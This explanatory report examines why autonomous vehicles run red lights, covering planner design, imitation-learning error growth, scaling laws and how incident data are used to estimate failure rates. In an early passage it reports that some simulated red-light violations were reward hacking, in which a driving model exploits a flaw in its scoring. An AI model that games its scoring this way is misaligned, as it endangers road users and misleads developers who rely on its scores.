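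In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without signals, and deliberately distorted what the car perceived in about half of them. Delaying the car's perception significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did making the car miss other vehicles.

A planner can run a light that has been red for some time, even though the decision should be easy. The planner in *DriveZero* (2026) received the colour of the light as data, so it did not have to recognise anything in an image. Its red-light violation rate was 3.88%, and adding a training objective for red lights reduced this to 2.03%. All six of the planner's overall scores also fell, because the benchmark does not count red-light violations, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the version that ran more red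 lights.

A planner can also prioritize the wrong goal. If it is set to keep a fixed gap behind the car ahead, and the stop line doesn't take priority over that gap, it may follow the car into the junction after the light has turned red.

Some counted violations result from how a test defines a violation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a manual check of 110 red-light violations in simulation. In about 84%, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, probably because the boundary was in different places in the training program and the test simulator. The other 16% were *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

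The last step turns the planner's decision into braking. Even if the car correctly decides to stop, it can slide over the stop line on a wet road or with worn brakes, as any car can.

### Two red lights with reported causes

In December 2016, a video showed one of Uber's automated test cars running a red light in San Francisco. Uber blamed the person monitoring the car and suspended them. *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017) cites a New York Times report that the cars' mapping program had failed to recognise at least six red lights. The newspaper relied on two anonymous employees and internal documents.

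If the report is right, people at Uber had traced the failures to one part of the system, as a modular design should allow. It is unclear what was wrong with that part. The map may have lacked those signals, or the program may have failed to recognise signals that were on the map. Correcting the map would fix only the first problem. The person in the car may also have failed to intervene, but that would not explain why the car needed someone to intervene.

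The second case occurred in Jerusalem in May 2018, when a car from Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driving technology, ran a red light with a television crew on board. According to BloombergQuint's *Why Intel's Mobileye Blew a Red Light While Showing Off Its Ride* (2018), Mobileye's chief executive said that the crew's wireless cameras had interfered with a transponder on the traffic light. The car's camera had correctly identified the light as red, but the car followed the transponder signal. In an early account, *Asleep at the wheel*, Bachner writes that the crew's equipment interfered with the car's sensors rather than the transponder.

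Mobileye had fitted the transponder "for extra safety", according to an EE Times report quoted in Image Sensors World's *Mobileye Autonomous Car Fails in Demo* (2018). The company said that detection and colour recognition both worked, and that the error came from how the car combined two conflicting sources. If the car had stopped whenever either source indicated red, the camera alone would have prevented the violation. However, under that rule the car would also stop unnecessarily whenever either source wrongly indicated red.

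SlashGear's *Mobileye Autonomous Car Runs Red Light, Blames TV Cameras* reports that Mobileye responded by shielding the electronics from interference. Shielding addresses this cause, but a transponder could give a wrong signal for other reasons, and the car would still need a safe way to handle conflicting signals. The interference explanation also comes from Mobileye, which had an interest in blaming something other than its software.

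### When one network does the whole task

An *end-to-end* system uses a single network, trained as a whole, to turn camera images and sometimes other sensor data into a path or direct commands for steering and speed. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, write that Tesla moved FSD to this design with version 12 in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They are enthusiastic about end-to-end driving, which they think copes better with unusual situations, but they also say the modular design is easier to debug and to improve part by part.

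An end-to-end network need not contain any single value that represents "the signal governing this lane is red". Engineers can replay the recorded images, change the colour of one lamp and see whether the car would now stop. These experiments can reveal what influenced the network, but they take more work than looking up each program's output in a log. Some networks also produce a separate description of the scene, but a red light in that description would not prove that the network used it when choosing to drive.

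In some of the FSD incidents that NHTSA is investigating, the car reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction. Because it stopped, it probably had not missed the signal altogether. It might have started moving in response to a neighbouring lane's green arrow or another car moving off, since both often coincide with a green light in recordings of human driving. People outside Tesla cannot tell which explanation is correct from the car's movements alone.

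Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end research systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and counted red-light violations on four sets of routes. Transfuser had between 0 and 0.21 violations per kilometre, and InterFuser had between 0.11 and 0.69. MILE and LMDrive did much worse, with up to 1.71 and 2.89 respectively. Most violations happened when the light had been red for a while, so they were not caused by misjudging a yellow light.

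The same researchers ran a separate set of tests in which the light turned yellow just as the car approached. InterFuser and MILE mostly crossed in time and seemed to do well, but both drove through when the light was red instead. They could pass most of the yellow-light tests while ignoring signals altogether. A modular design helps only if its parts work. Of four modular systems that had taken the same tests earlier, three could both stop and proceed safely, and the fourth could not.

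These results are weak evidence about the cars now on sale. The four end-to-end systems were small research models with top speeds between 4 and 6.5 metres a second, and a better end-to-end system can be good at stopping for red lights. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) found that red-light violations were very rare compared with collisions for TF++, another end-to-end model.

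Many developers test a network by comparing its planned path with the path that a human driver took, without letting the network drive. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that such a test cannot reveal a traffic violation, because the network never carries out its plan.

### What lidar, maps and explicit rules can fix

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it does not register the colour of a lamp. It can locate a traffic signal's housing and help the car find its position on a map, which makes it easier to match signals to lanes. It can also detect crossing traffic in time to avoid a crash after the car has made a mistake. Three of the four end-to-end systems that Li and colleagues tested used lidar, including LMDrive, which had the highest violation rate.

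The main benefit of a map is that it shows where the car should expect a signal. If the map contains a signal that the camera does not detect, the car can slow down and prepare to stop. This helps when glare, occlusion or a power cut could otherwise make the junction appear to have no signals. A map cannot show a signal's current colour, and it does not help with a temporary signal that road workers put up that morning.

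An explicit rule, such as "never cross the stop line while the governing signal is red", can block a bad plan. It would have prevented the violations in *DriveZero* in which the planner had the correct colour but drove through anyway. But the rule depends on the earlier steps, and it won't stop the car if they output green for a red light. A rule also covers only the situations its designers thought of. InterFuser's rule-based safety module adjusts the car's speed to nearby vehicles and obstacles, but the system still ran red lights. Rules also need exceptions, for example when a police officer waves the car through, and each exception can go wrong, as Waymo's feature for making way for buses did.

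The hardest choice is what the car should do when it cannot identify the light's colour. Treating every unclear signal as red would prevent many violations, including some caused by glare. It would also make the car brake for green lights, and the driver behind might not react in time. InterFuser often stopped in the middle of the road at red lights, well short of the junction. It then stayed there through several light changes and failed to finish some routes in the time allowed.

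## Why does more training reduce these errors without ending them?

Developers train driving networks largely by *imitation learning*, which uses recordings of human drivers. For each recorded moment, the network uses the sensor data to predict what the driver did next. The training program then adjusts the network's numerical settings to bring the prediction closer to what the driver did. More recordings improve the network because they cover more kinds of junction, weather and traffic. The remaining errors have several causes, and extra recordings help with some of them much more than with others.

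### Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A human driver who stops at a red light usually stops behind the line, with the signal in view. Suppose a network brakes slightly late and stops two metres past the line, where the signal is above the top edge of the camera image. Good drivers rarely stop there, so few recordings show what a good driver does next. The network's next output is therefore less reliable, and another error can take the car even further from the situations in its training data.

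Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the network errs at a moment taken from the human's own driving, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. If errors had no effect on later decisions, we would expect εT of them. In the worst case, one error takes the car into unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive, and every later decision is wrong too. An error at step t then causes T − t more, and adding these up over the drive gives about εT²/2. The general bound on the extra errors is

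εT².

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute, so T is 600. If ε is one in a million, εT is 0.0006 and εT² is 0.36. The first figure means one wrong decision in about 28 hours, and the second means as many as one every three minutes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that some problems do show this quadratic growth, and proposes a remedy called DAgger. The network drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the network gets into, and the developers add these corrections to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the network reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a car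 that has drifted 20 centimetres and can steer back. If the expert cannot recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the remedy does not improve the bound.

Supervised cars produce similar data whenever a driver takes over, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out, although only for errors the driver notices. Simulation can supply corrections without putting anyone at risk. Both sources of data can stop errors from multiplying, but they leave ε above zero, so a fleet will continue to make errors for as long as it drives.

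Later theoretical papers disagree about how severely errors multiply. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, with a suitable training objective, the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total penalty for errors in a drive is bounded and that some network of the chosen kind can match the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that for actions that vary smoothly, such as steering, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, though sufficiently varied expert data prevents this. Neither paper establishes which case applies to a production car.

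### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also predict human driving well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

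The car ahead can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 recorded cases, the car ahead moves off when our signal allows it. A network that ignores the signal and follows that car will be right 99.9% of the time. But it will run a red light when the car ahead does, or when that car makes a turn on a green arrow that does not apply to our lane. The Teslas that reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove on may have followed such a cue.

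The network's own previous action is another misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. During a 30-second wait at a red light, a car that makes ten decisions a second repeats its previous decision 299 times out of 300. A network that only copies its previous action would therefore be right 99.7% of the time during that wait without using the signal. The same network will tend to keep going when it approaches a red light at a steady speed.

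Ordinary tests can miss this problem because they use the same kind of recordings as the training. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which some networks received the car's recent path and others did not. The networks with the path were better at predicting recorded driving they hadn't trained on, but when they drove, they covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions as the others. In their own tests on games and simple control tasks, de Haan and colleagues gave networks a misleading cue and increased the number of demonstrations. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without the cue or never matched them.

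Shortcuts of this kind persist in recent systems. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that learned from an expert program how to overtake obstacles. In its training data, every car that began to turn out of its lane completed the overtake. When the researchers manually rotated the car in front of oncoming traffic, the planner chose a higher speed the further they turned it. To correct this, the planner needed examples in which a car starts to pull out and then has to stop. More examples of successful overtakes would not have helped, however many were added.

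### Rare cases contribute little

Cases that separate the right cue from the wrong one are rare, as are many dangerous situations. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this rarity slows learning. At each step, the training program averages the changes that each example in a batch would make to the network's settings. If nearly all the examples are routine, their random variation can hide the effect of the few that matter.

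Liu and Feng quantify this under two assumptions: routine examples contribute nothing on average, and the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical. If one example in 10^r is critical, an estimate from all the data has at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate from the critical examples alone. They acknowledge that the second assumption is most plausible early in training. Later, a network that has mastered routine driving may get much larger corrections from the cases it still gets wrong.

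*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo models trained on 541 million examples from 447,000 hours of driving. A situation that appears in one example in a million would appear 541 times. But the examples overlap, with about nine taken from each 30-second recording, so those 541 could come from as few as 60 separate events. Examples of critical situations become even scarcer as driving improves, because a safer car gets into fewer of them.

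This explains errors at unusual red lights better than errors at ordinary red lights, which appear often in any city recording. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) stress that failures also occur in routine driving, and cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving also takes place in ordinary conditions, so this share does not show that rare conditions are safe. A crash record may also classify a situation as ordinary when something in it, such as an odd reflection on a signal lens, was unusual for the network.

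### Mistakes in the data

More training data can average out random labelling errors, but not consistent ones. If labellers mark 1% of red lamps wrongly at random, the best prediction for a red lamp is still red. But if they consistently overlook small red arrows, a network will learn to ignore those arrows, and more data from the same labellers will reinforce the error. The test data will probably contain the same mistake, so the network may still score well.

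Traffic violations by human drivers have a similar effect. Suppose that 1% of recorded drivers enter a certain kind of junction just after the light turns red. A network that reproduces the full range of human behaviour will also run the light 1% of the time, however many recordings it is trained on. If the network instead always chooses the most common action, it will avoid this error but copy any bad habit that most drivers share, such as rolling through a stop sign on an empty street.

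Developers can filter some bad driving out of their training data. Baniodeh and colleagues used only driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe selecting good driving for the imitation stage, but they still expect imitation to reproduce human biases. *DriveZero* counted a red-light violation only in scenes where the recorded human had complied, so it did not penalise a planner for running a light that the human also ran. Outsiders do not know how many violations remain in the companies' training data.

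### New vehicles and new software

A network trained on today's roads can fail when conditions change. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum that developers have to keep updating their models for new vehicles, construction zones and traffic patterns. She describes a crash in March 2023 in which a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model had also rejected correct lidar detections of the bus. Articulated buses were not new in 2023, so the crash is better evidence of a gap in the model than of changing road conditions, although a new type of vehicle could expose the same weakness.

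Training that improves a network's behaviour at red lights can also worsen its behaviour at green ones, because the same numerical settings affect its response to many situations. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) reports such a trade-off in a driving model that was given an explicit representation of the traffic light's state and trained with extra emphasis on selected driving behaviour. The share of cases in which the model's planned path overshot a red light fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The model did not drive in this test, and the differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

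The clearest public example of a regression in cars on the road is the August 2025 release that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. Developers can replay recorded drives through a new version before they release it, but this catches a regression only if the recordings include a situation that triggers it.

### How quickly errors fall

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much additional training helps. They trained 84 models of different sizes, using amounts of computation that varied more than a hundredfold. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the movements of up to eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The history included the state of the traffic lights as data, so the study did not test whether a model could recognise a signal in an image.

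The main measure was the *loss*, which falls when a model assigns a higher probability to what the road users actually did. The loss fell roughly as a power law with the amount of computation. For the best results, a tenfold increase in computation required about 2.8 times as much data and a model 4.3 times as large.

The researchers then adapted the models to drive in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also declined with more computation. The study did not count red-light violations separately, so it does not show how fast those decline. The researchers warn that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for the driving measures.

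In a *power law*, the error rate E depends on the amount of data D as

E = kD^(−b),

where k and b are constants. Cutting the error rate by a factor f takes f^(1/b) times the data. If b = 0.3, a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 times the data. That exponent is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Exponent b | Data needed to halve the errors | Data needed to cut them tenfold |
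|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

With an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold increase in miles halves the errors, whether from one million to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. A developer with a billion miles would need a total of 2.15 trillion to cut its errors tenfold. That is about two-thirds of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024).

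Some of those miles could come from watching other people drive. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of observing other road users were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. But a company cannot screen those road users as it screens its own drivers, so the data will include their violations.

### Is there a floor?

Some people conclude from the slow decline that errors will level off above zero. A pure power law has no such floor. It approaches zero, however slowly, and any target above zero is reachable with enough data. A floor requires an extra constant c:

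E = kD^(−b) + c.

Waymo's results fit this second form better. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant comes mainly from the limited size of their dataset, the overlap between examples and the basic description of each scene that the models received. A developer can change all three, and the researchers do not conclude that they have found the limit of what a model can learn.

The two forms are hard to tell apart from a short stretch of the curve. Suppose one error rate starts at 100 and follows a power law with b = 0.3. Another starts at 100 but has a floor of 5 and an exponent of 0.3235. Both fall to about 50 with ten times the data. With 100 times the data, they are 25.1 and 26.4, a difference that noise could easily hide. With a million times the data, they are 1.6 and 6.1.

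Even a real floor in the loss would not imply a floor in red-light violations. Two good drivers in the same situation may brake at slightly different moments. A model can never predict those differences perfectly, so they will always add to the loss, but the car can still stop at every red light. The loss can also keep falling as the model gets better at predicting ordinary lane-keeping, while its behaviour at a rare kind of signal stays the same.

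The argument that errors cannot fall below some minimum rate is strongest when the training method and sensors are fixed. More training won't eliminate errors if a system only imitates drivers who sometimes run red lights, or if it must read a traffic light that glare has erased from the image. Developers can lower the first limit by changing the training objective, and can deal with the second by adding sensors or making the car slow down. The evidence therefore supports a slow decline in basic errors under ordinary training, and perhaps a minimum rate for particular designs, but not a fixed minimum for all designs.

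### Falling faster than the curve

The figure of 2,150 times applies if a developer collects more examples of every situation. Suppose instead that it collects more examples of just one situation, which appears in 541 of Waymo's 541 million examples. Getting 2,150 times as many would take about 1.2 million examples, which would enlarge the dataset by only 0.2%.

Recent experiments show that targeted training can produce large gains. *TrafficSignBench* tested planners in simulation on 34 traffic signs, counting a case as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. Additional training on an expert's handling of the signs raised the success rate of one planner, PlanT 2, from 5.9% to 72.3%. The rate dropped to 15.4% when the researchers withheld the identity of the signs, so the planner had learned to use that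 information. Even with that information, it violated the sign in 3.4% of cases, which would be intolerable on a public road. In *RedLight-VLA*, the modified model did better than the original at red lights with 25% less data, but it still made more false stops at green.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a network by rewarding good outcomes, so the network does not have to copy human drivers' violations. A reward for obeying red lights nearly halved violations in *DriveZero*. Most such training takes place in simulation, where developers can create dangerous situations at will. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker's researchers report that this training made a driving network safer and better at following traffic rules. They tested it in simulation too, so an unrealistic feature of the simulator could have helped it in both training and testing.

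Adding explicit modules also reduces errors. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* added separate recognition of lights and signs to two driving systems based on language models, LMDrive and BEVDriver. Violations at red lights and stop signs decreased, though more consistently at red lights. This may be because signs were relatively infrequent in the test.

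All these methods work best on errors that developers have already identified. Once a company knows that sun glare on traffic signals causes errors, it can collect a million examples, but it can't do the same for a situation nobody has thought of. Random variation in a simulator may produce some of these unforeseen situations, but only those the simulator can represent. The residual failure rate comes from the situations that remain undiscovered, so targeted training can reduce a known error very quickly while the total error rate falls much more slowly.

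### Does statistical learning lack judgement?

Cummings thinks missing data is only part of the problem, because a statistical model can predict what will happen next but cannot assess whether the prediction is good enough to act on. She gives the example of a Cruise car that began a left turn in front of an oncoming car in June 2022. Halfway through, it braked and stopped in the junction because it had predicted that the oncoming car would turn. That car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the Cruise, injuring people in both vehicles. She concludes that such models struggle with even basic operations when the world differs from their training data. Brookings, quoting her, suggests that these problems may be intrinsic to machine learning.

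Nebot and Berrio Perez present the developers' reply that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to unusual pedestrians, construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to do so. Reinforcement learning can then push the network beyond human performance by rewarding safety directly. Nebot and Berrio Perez concede that poorly designed rewards and unrealistic simulation can limit the gains. Waymo's scaling study gives the reply some support, since simulated failures fell as training increased.

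Neither side has shown that its view holds for every kind of basic error. Cummings wrote in 2023 about systems that are now old, and a better prediction of the oncoming car might have prevented the Cruise crash without anything we would call judgement. Part of her claim can be tested by checking whether a network's confidence reliably drops in the cases it gets wrong. If it does, the car can slow down or stop in those cases, which is much of what a cautious learner does.

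Shortcuts are a problem for this solution, because a network that has learned to follow the car ahead may be highly confident when it wrongly follows that car through a red light. Some developers hope that models will reason better about a scene if they describe it in language. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) finds it unclear whether the resulting gains in driving come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language. Cummings's warning therefore still applies to unfamiliar situations. But we can't use it to estimate how often a car will fail, and a car without judgement in her sense could still run fewer red lights than a person.

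## What can reports from supervised cars say about the failure rate?

Most failures of a supervised car leave no public record, because nobody has to report a failure that the driver corrects in time. The share that becomes public is small, but its exact size is unknown and differs between sources.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed 75 automated-vehicle incidents that the media had reported between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. By May 2025, California alone had 821 official collision reports, according to a table in *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025). The two counts cover different places and kinds of car, but the press clearly misses most collisions, and a car that a driver stops in time is much less newsworthy than a collision.

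### Crashes that companies must report

The main official source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021 and applies only to the companies it names. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. For a supervised system, the company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash had at least one of these results:

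- a death
- someone's transport to hospital
- an airbag deployment in any vehicle involved
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user

The company must report the crash within five days of learning of it, even if it has not verified the facts. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day.

The rules for driverless systems are stricter. They also cover crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed and many that cause only property damage. If a Tesla on FSD runs a red light and dents another car without hurting anyone or setting off an airbag, Tesla does not have to report the collision, but Waymo would. Neither company has to report that a car ran the light if it hit nothing.

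The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over too late, but also some in which the driver had been in control for a while. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* describes a Model Y that crossed a median in August 2026 and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. Tesla confirmed that FSD or Autopilot, its older and simpler driver-assistance system, had been active within 30 seconds of the impact. This doesn't show that the system was steering when the car left its lane.

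NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report their mileage or the number of cars they have on the road. It warns that the data are not statistically representative, because makers differ in how they learn of crashes. Some cars send crash data to the maker within moments, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on supervised systems from all makers, or roughly 310 a month. Tesla's large share could reflect worse driving, more miles or better crash detection, since its cars transmit crash data.

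Rule changes also make it harder to compare counts over time. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer file duplicate reports on the same crash unless they have different information, and driverless fleets can leave out some minor collisions. A drop in reports after that date does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form while it works on a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects requests to add mileage and near misses, and keeps the 30-second window. NHTSA calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it is not designed for comparing technologies. That is a reasonable defence of the order's original purpose, since investigators can find a defect from one well-documented crash without knowing how many miles other cars drove. NHTSA can also demand mileage during an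 investigation, as it did when it asked Tesla for monthly FSD miles in December 2025. But the decision leaves the public crash data without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Complaints, takeovers and videos

Owner complaints can reveal failures that did not end in a crash, and they made up most of the 80 reports NHTSA had gathered on FSD's traffic violations by December 2025. But drivers who brake in time have little reason to file a complaint, and NHTSA does not verify complaints before counting them.

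California requires companies that test automated cars to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, in which the human takes over or the system gives up control. Unlike NHTSA's data, these reports include the mileage needed to calculate a rate, but they don't cover privately owned Teslas, because FSD is a supervised system. Zhai and colleagues also find that the descriptions of disengagements are brief and depend on the human driver's own account.

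A disengagement rate depends on the driver's caution as well as on the software. Suppose two test drivers use the same software, which would run a red light once in 10,000 miles, and both take over to prevent it. In the same distance, the first driver also takes over nine times as a precaution when nothing would have gone wrong, and the second does so once. The first driver therefore takes over once per 1,000 miles and the second once per 5,000 miles, a fivefold difference.

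Some Tesla owners log their FSD miles and takeovers and pool the logs online. The logs include a denominator, but the owners are volunteers who judge for themselves whether a takeover was necessary. The logs also cover too few miles to measure rare errors well. If owners log 100,000 miles on one software version without a red-light failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 33,000 miles, by the rule of three. Such logs are more useful for errors that happen every few hundred miles.

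Online videos have the strongest selection bias. Zhai and colleagues searched more than 300,000 videos with phrases such as "ADAS crash" (ADAS means advanced driver-assistance system) and kept 2,119. These included 1,040 collisions and 477 system errors that a driver corrected. That ratio of about two collisions per corrected error doesn't represent ordinary driving, because collisions attract viewers and the researchers searched for crashes. The videos can help engineers see how a system fails, but they can't show how often it does.

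### Estimating the rate from reports and from crashes

Let M be the number of miles driven with the system engaged, λ the failure rate per mile, and r the share of failures that somebody reports. A failure here means that the car would have broken the rule if the driver had done nothing. The expected number of reports is

R = Mλr, so λ = R / (Mr).

We can also estimate the rate from crashes. Let m be the chance that the driver misses a failure and does not correct it in time, and let c be the chance that a missed failure ends in a crash. The expected number of crashes is

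C = Mλmc, so λ = C / (Mmc).

Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that in November 2025 Tesla claimed 6.4 billion FSD miles. If we use that figure for M, NHTSA's 80 reports amount to one per 80 million miles. If we also assume that people report one failure in 1,000, the failure rate is one per 80,000 miles.

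NHTSA's investigation began with six red-light crashes, which gives an estimated crash rate of one per 1.07 billion miles. If we assume that drivers miss 1% of red-light failures and that a tenth of the missed failures end in a crash, then one failure in 1,000 leads to a crash, and the failure rate is about one per 1.1 million miles.

An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year with FSD would have to correct a failure about once every eight years at the higher rate, and about once every 107 years at the lower one. The values of r, m and c in these examples are all guesses, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to choose between the two rates. Other guesses that are hard to rule out give very different results.

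| Assumptions | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|
| People report 1 failure in 100 | 1 per 800,000 miles |
| People report 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 80,000 miles |
| People report 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 8,000 miles |
| Drivers miss 5% of failures, and 30% of those end in a crash | 1 per 16 million miles |
| Drivers miss 1%, and 10% of those end in a crash | 1 per 1.1 million miles |
| Drivers miss 0.2%, and 3% of those end in a crash | 1 per 64,000 miles |

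The top three rows use the 80 reports, and the others use the six crashes. Random variation adds some uncertainty too. The 95% interval for a count of six is 2.2 to 13.1, so with the middle set of crash assumptions, the rate could be anywhere from one per 490,000 miles to one per 2.9 million. Those limits differ by a factor of about six, whereas the rates from the three sets of crash assumptions differ by a factor of 250. More crashes would narrow the interval, but we would still not know how many failures the drivers had caught.

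### Why the two estimates disagree

The estimates of one failure per 80,000 miles and one per 1.1 million miles differ by a factor of about 13. Both use the same mileage and assume that we see one failure in 1,000, so the difference comes entirely from the counts of 80 reports and six crashes. These counts measure different things, since the 80 reports include driving on the wrong side of the road and going straight from turn-only lanes, while the six crashes all involved red lights.

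The comparison is fairer if it counts only red-light failures. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it had 19 red-light reports besides the six crashes. If people report one failure in 1,000, those 19 reports imply one red-light failure per 337,000 miles. This narrows the gap from a factor of 13 to about three.

We can close the rest of the gap by changing a guess. If people report one failure in 316, the reports and the crashes both imply one failure per 1.1 million miles. This agreement would not confirm the rate. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

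R / C = r / (mc),

in which M and λ have both cancelled. The two counts together can only tell us that a failure is about three times as likely to produce one of those reports as to end in a crash. If people report one failure in 3,160 and one in 10,000 ends in a crash, the counts fit just as well, but the failure rate is ten times as high.

The mileage doesn't match the reports either. Koopman takes the 6.4 billion miles to be a worldwide lifetime total, while NHTSA's reports come from the United States. The total was published in November 2025, between NHTSA's October count of red-light reports and its December count of 80. It also includes miles driven before 2024, when FSD still relied on hand-written rules, and the failure rate of that older program is weak evidence about the newer one.

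Suppose that 80% of the miles were driven in the United States and half of those were on the software versions involved in the reports. Only 2.56 billion miles would then be relevant, and both estimates of the failure rate would be two and a half times as high.

Counting highway miles lowers the red-light rate further. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, puts non-highway driving at 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report. If that share applies to all 6.4 billion miles, about 2.3 billion were on roads where red lights are common. The crash estimate then becomes one failure per 384,000 non-highway miles, before any adjustment for country or software version.

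The count of six crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA cited them as grounds for an investigation and did not present them as a complete list. A missed red light appears in the order's data only if it leads to a crash serious enough to report, so c must be the chance of a *reportable* crash. Many collisions at junctions happen at low speed and would not have to be reported.

### What Tesla's "times safer" figures measure

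Tesla's safety reports compare collisions per mile and do not estimate how often the software fails. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer. Tesla revised its method that November and then claimed about seven times fewer major collisions than the average US driver. Motorhead gives the company's more recent figure as nine times.

The comparison depends on what counts as a major collision. Tesla counts mainly those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed in its own car. For the US average, Tesla says it divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in a federal survey of crashes. That survey covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. A car can need towing because of a broken wheel or radiator, even if no airbag deployed. By Tesla's description, a car with minor damage could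 also count in the US figure if the other car in the crash was towed.

In May 2026 Reuters published a reanalysis by Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and a former NHTSA statistician. He compared airbag crashes in Teslas with those in all cars, using a category that was already in the federal data. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average driver. Tesla had calculated ten times using its own method. Two other researchers checked Benedetti's calculation and agreed with it.

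Other problems with the comparison kept Benedetti from concluding that FSD was three times safer. The average US vehicle is 12.8 years old, compared with 4.1 for the average Tesla, and many older cars lack automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. The ten-times figure also included Autopilot, which owners use mostly on highways, where there are far fewer crashes per mile. Tesla's revised method leaves out Autopilot but still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If the same correction applied to the claim of seven times, the figure would fall to a little over two, though Reuters did not publish that calculation.

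Tesla defends the survey as the closest match in severity to the crashes Tesla tracks. A broader federal sample would have been a worse match, since about 72% of its crashes involved only property damage. Tesla also points out that drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, which makes the US crash rate look too low and so understates FSD's advantage. This is fair in principle, but NHTSA's estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported applies to those with only property damage, and people probably report a larger share of crashes that require a tow truck.

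The separate US averages for highway and other driving are estimates that depend on another assumption. The federal data do not divide roads as Tesla does, so Tesla split the national rate by assuming that the US fleet follows the same pattern as its own manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way.

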